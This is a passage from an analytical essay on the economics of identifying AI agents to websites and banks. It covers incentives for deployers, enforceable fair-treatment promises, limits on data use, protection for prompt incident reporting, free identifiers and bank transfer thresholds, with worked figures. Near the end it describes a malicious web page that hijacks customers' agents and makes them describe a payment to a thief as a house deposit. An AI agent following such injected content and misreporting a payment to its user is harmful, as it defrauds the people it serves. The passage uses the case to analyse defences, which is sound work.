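A site that already serves most anonymous agents can't offer identified ones much more access, but it can offer them a cheaper way to do the task. In the earlier restaurant example, an agent could book a table in one exchange instead of nine. If each exchange costs the deployer one cent in computing, and only identified agents can use the shorter route, identification saves the deployer eight cents per booking. That is more than the five cents identification costs in the earlier model, so the deployer gains even if the restaurant would have served the agent anyway.

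A restaurant that rewards identified agents with a new interface has to build and maintain it, so this reward suits large sites and shared platforms such as Shopify better than a single small business. The interface also makes false bookings easier for abusive users. If agents become a large part of its business, the restaurant may stop maintaining the pages that unidentified visitors use, which would gradually turn the reward into a penalty for not having an identifier.

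### Making a promise of fair treatment believable

In the earlier model, a deployer would identify its agents voluntarily only if it thought the chance of the site later refusing them was below about 11%. A site could make a higher risk acceptable by promising not to refuse identified agents and agreeing to compensate the deployer if it broke that promise. Suppose the deployer puts the chance of refusal at 30%. Identifying the agent is then worth an average of 0.70 × 0.90 × $0.50 − $0.05 = $0.265 per task, compared with $0.35 for staying anonymous. If the site had to pay the deployer $0.29 for each identified task it wrongly refused, identification would become slightly more profitable than anonymity.

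To enforce such a promise, the deployer has to detect when the site breaks it. The deployer could send pairs of similar requests, one with an identifier and one without, as Chen and colleagues did with browser and AI names. The contract would have to allow these tests, because otherwise the site could treat the requests without identifiers as a violation.

The promise would also need a security exception, which a shop could misuse. Instance identifiers allow a narrower exception. The shop could keep the right to block any session it can show to be harmful, but agree to refuse the whole product only if abuse passes a stated level, such as the 3.8% at which an average request became unprofitable in the earlier example. Shops with the most to gain from excluding rivals would still have the least reason to sign, so contracts of this kind would probably spread first among retailers that already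 want agents' business.

### Limiting what recipients can do with the data

Some of the cost of being traceable comes from users who leave because they dislike being tracked, or from competitors that study the deployer's traffic, rather than from responsibility for harm. Suppose these losses account for two of the four cents in the earlier model. If limits on data use removed them, the deployer would need an access improvement of six percentage points instead of ten.

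A rule could bar sites from using identifiers for advertising, personalized pricing or training AI models, and require sites to delete them after a set period. Such a rule is hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily tell why a price changed. Neely warns that a company that sees sessions at many businesses can learn patterns of demand that no single business can see, and can use them for price discrimination and targeted advertising. A ban that applied only to the individual businesses would not cover that company.

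Technical limits, such as site-specific identifiers, are harder to break than rules, but they make investigators more dependent on the deployer.

### Protecting deployers that report quickly

A deployer that finds a serious fault in its agents may not report it if doing so brings a fine. In US aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a licence suspension, as long as no crime or accident was involved. A similar rule for AI could waive or reduce fines for deployers that promptly report an incident and supply records of the affected sessions. This would lower the legal part of E and make the records more useful to the deployer that keeps them.

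The rule needs a clear starting point, and its deadline could run from the day a victim's complaint arrives, because instance identifiers let the complaint name the session and date. If the deadline ran from the day the deployer discovered the problem, a deployer that didn't look for problems would never miss it. Discovery can also take months, as when Anthropic learned only in late September 2026 what its test model had done in May.

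Protection from fines doesn't reduce the compensation a deployer owes, which may be the larger cost. In the earlier liability example, keeping session records cost the worse deployer an extra $2,250 per incident. For that deployer to gain from keeping them, the law would have to excuse more than a quarter of the $9,000 the deployer expected to pay in compensation, and victims would bear the loss. A penalty for missing records would put the cost on the deployer instead.

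### Free identifiers for people without a deployer

Free, automated issuance of identifiers would remove most of the fixed cost that discourages people from identifying agents they run at home. Fortune describes a Cloudflare service that gives any user a permanent web address as an identity. The user can remain pseudonymous and can assign the address to several agents, so it identifies a user rather than an instance. If every shop sees the same address, shops can also use it to track the user across sites, a problem that a new code for each site would avoid.

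HTTPS shows how free issuance affects trust. PhishLabs, a security company, found that 49% of phishing sites had certificates in the third quarter of 2018, up from 25% a year earlier. The certificates were genuine and confirmed only who controlled the domain, as intended, but some visitors took the browser's padlock as a sign that the site was honest.

Sites could give a new free identifier the same small allowance as an anonymous visitor, then increase it after weeks of good behaviour. An abuser would then have to wait before doing much damage. A determined abuser could still create thousands of identifiers at once and let them all age, so sites would need another check before allowing anything expensive. Issuers also shouldn't require a minimum amount of traffic, which Agent Community criticised as a barrier in Cloudflare's programme.

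### A bank that asks only about large transfers

Suppose a bank's customers use agents to make 100,000 transfers a month, 5,000 of them above $1,000. Each month thieves use agents to take $8,000 from each of ten accounts, and the bank refunds the $80,000. The bank then starts requiring agents' transfers above $1,000 to carry the deployer's signature and an instance identifier, and the customer must approve the amount and the recipient. A customer whose agent has no identifier can make the payment herself in the bank's app.

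The user notices little change. Her agent still pays a $60 electricity bill without asking, but she has to approve her $1,400 rent payment on her phone. The bank already knows her name and her landlord's, so the only new thing it learns about her is which agent service she uses. Someone who runs an agent at home loses some convenience but can still pay the rent.

The deployer can no longer make large transfers anonymously. With the earlier figures, access to them is worth 0.90 × $0.50 = $0.45 per transfer. If its agents wrongly send $8,000 once in every 10,000 large transfers and the deployer has to repay it, the expected cost is 80 cents per transfer. That is more than the access is worth, so the deployer would leave large transfers to its users. But if users catch nine out of ten mistakes when they approve payments, the expected cost falls to eight cents. After another cent for issuing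 the identifier, the deployer gains 36 cents per transfer, so it has a strong reason to make the details of each payment easy to check. It spends nothing on identifiers for the other 95,000 transfers.

**The fraudster** responds by splitting the $8,000 into eight transfers of $1,000, none of which is above the limit. The bank therefore has to apply the limit to the total that agents send from an account in a week. Suppose a stolen login costs the thief $300 and customers notice a theft within a week:

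| Weekly limit before an identifier is needed | Honest transfers a month that need one | Thief's profit from each stolen login |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 0 | $7,700 |
| $5,000 | 600 | $4,700 |
| $1,000 | 7,000 | $700 |
| $250 | 35,000 | −$50 |

If the bank sets the threshold for requiring identifiers at $1,000, theft is much less profitable but still worthwhile. Lowering the threshold to $250 makes theft unprofitable, but the bank then has to ask for identifiers on more than a third of all agent transfers, including many that carry little risk.

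The bank saves $70,000 a month with the $1,000 limit if the ten thieves keep using unidentified agents. But a thief with a stolen password can log in through an ordinary browser and pretend to be the customer. If four of the ten do so and still take $8,000 each, the bank loses $38,000 a month. If all ten do, it saves nothing. The bank therefore has to require equally strong approval for large transfers that people appear to make themselves.

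Once it does, the approval prevents most of the thefts, and the identifier adds less. According to PyTorchKR, Mercury already sends a transfer requested by an agent only after the request passes the account's approval policy. This policy limits what the agent can do but does not identify the agent's session.

The instance identifier becomes useful when customer approval fails to stop a fraud. Suppose a malicious web page hijacks ten customers' agents and makes each one describe an $8,000 payment to the thief as a house deposit. All ten customers approve. When the first customer complains, the bank sends the session's identifier to the deployer, which opens the log, finds the page, and stops the other sessions that have read it. If six of the remaining nine payments haven't gone out, the bank avoids $48,000 in refunds. With only the deployer's signature, finding the log would take longer,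 and more payments could go through.
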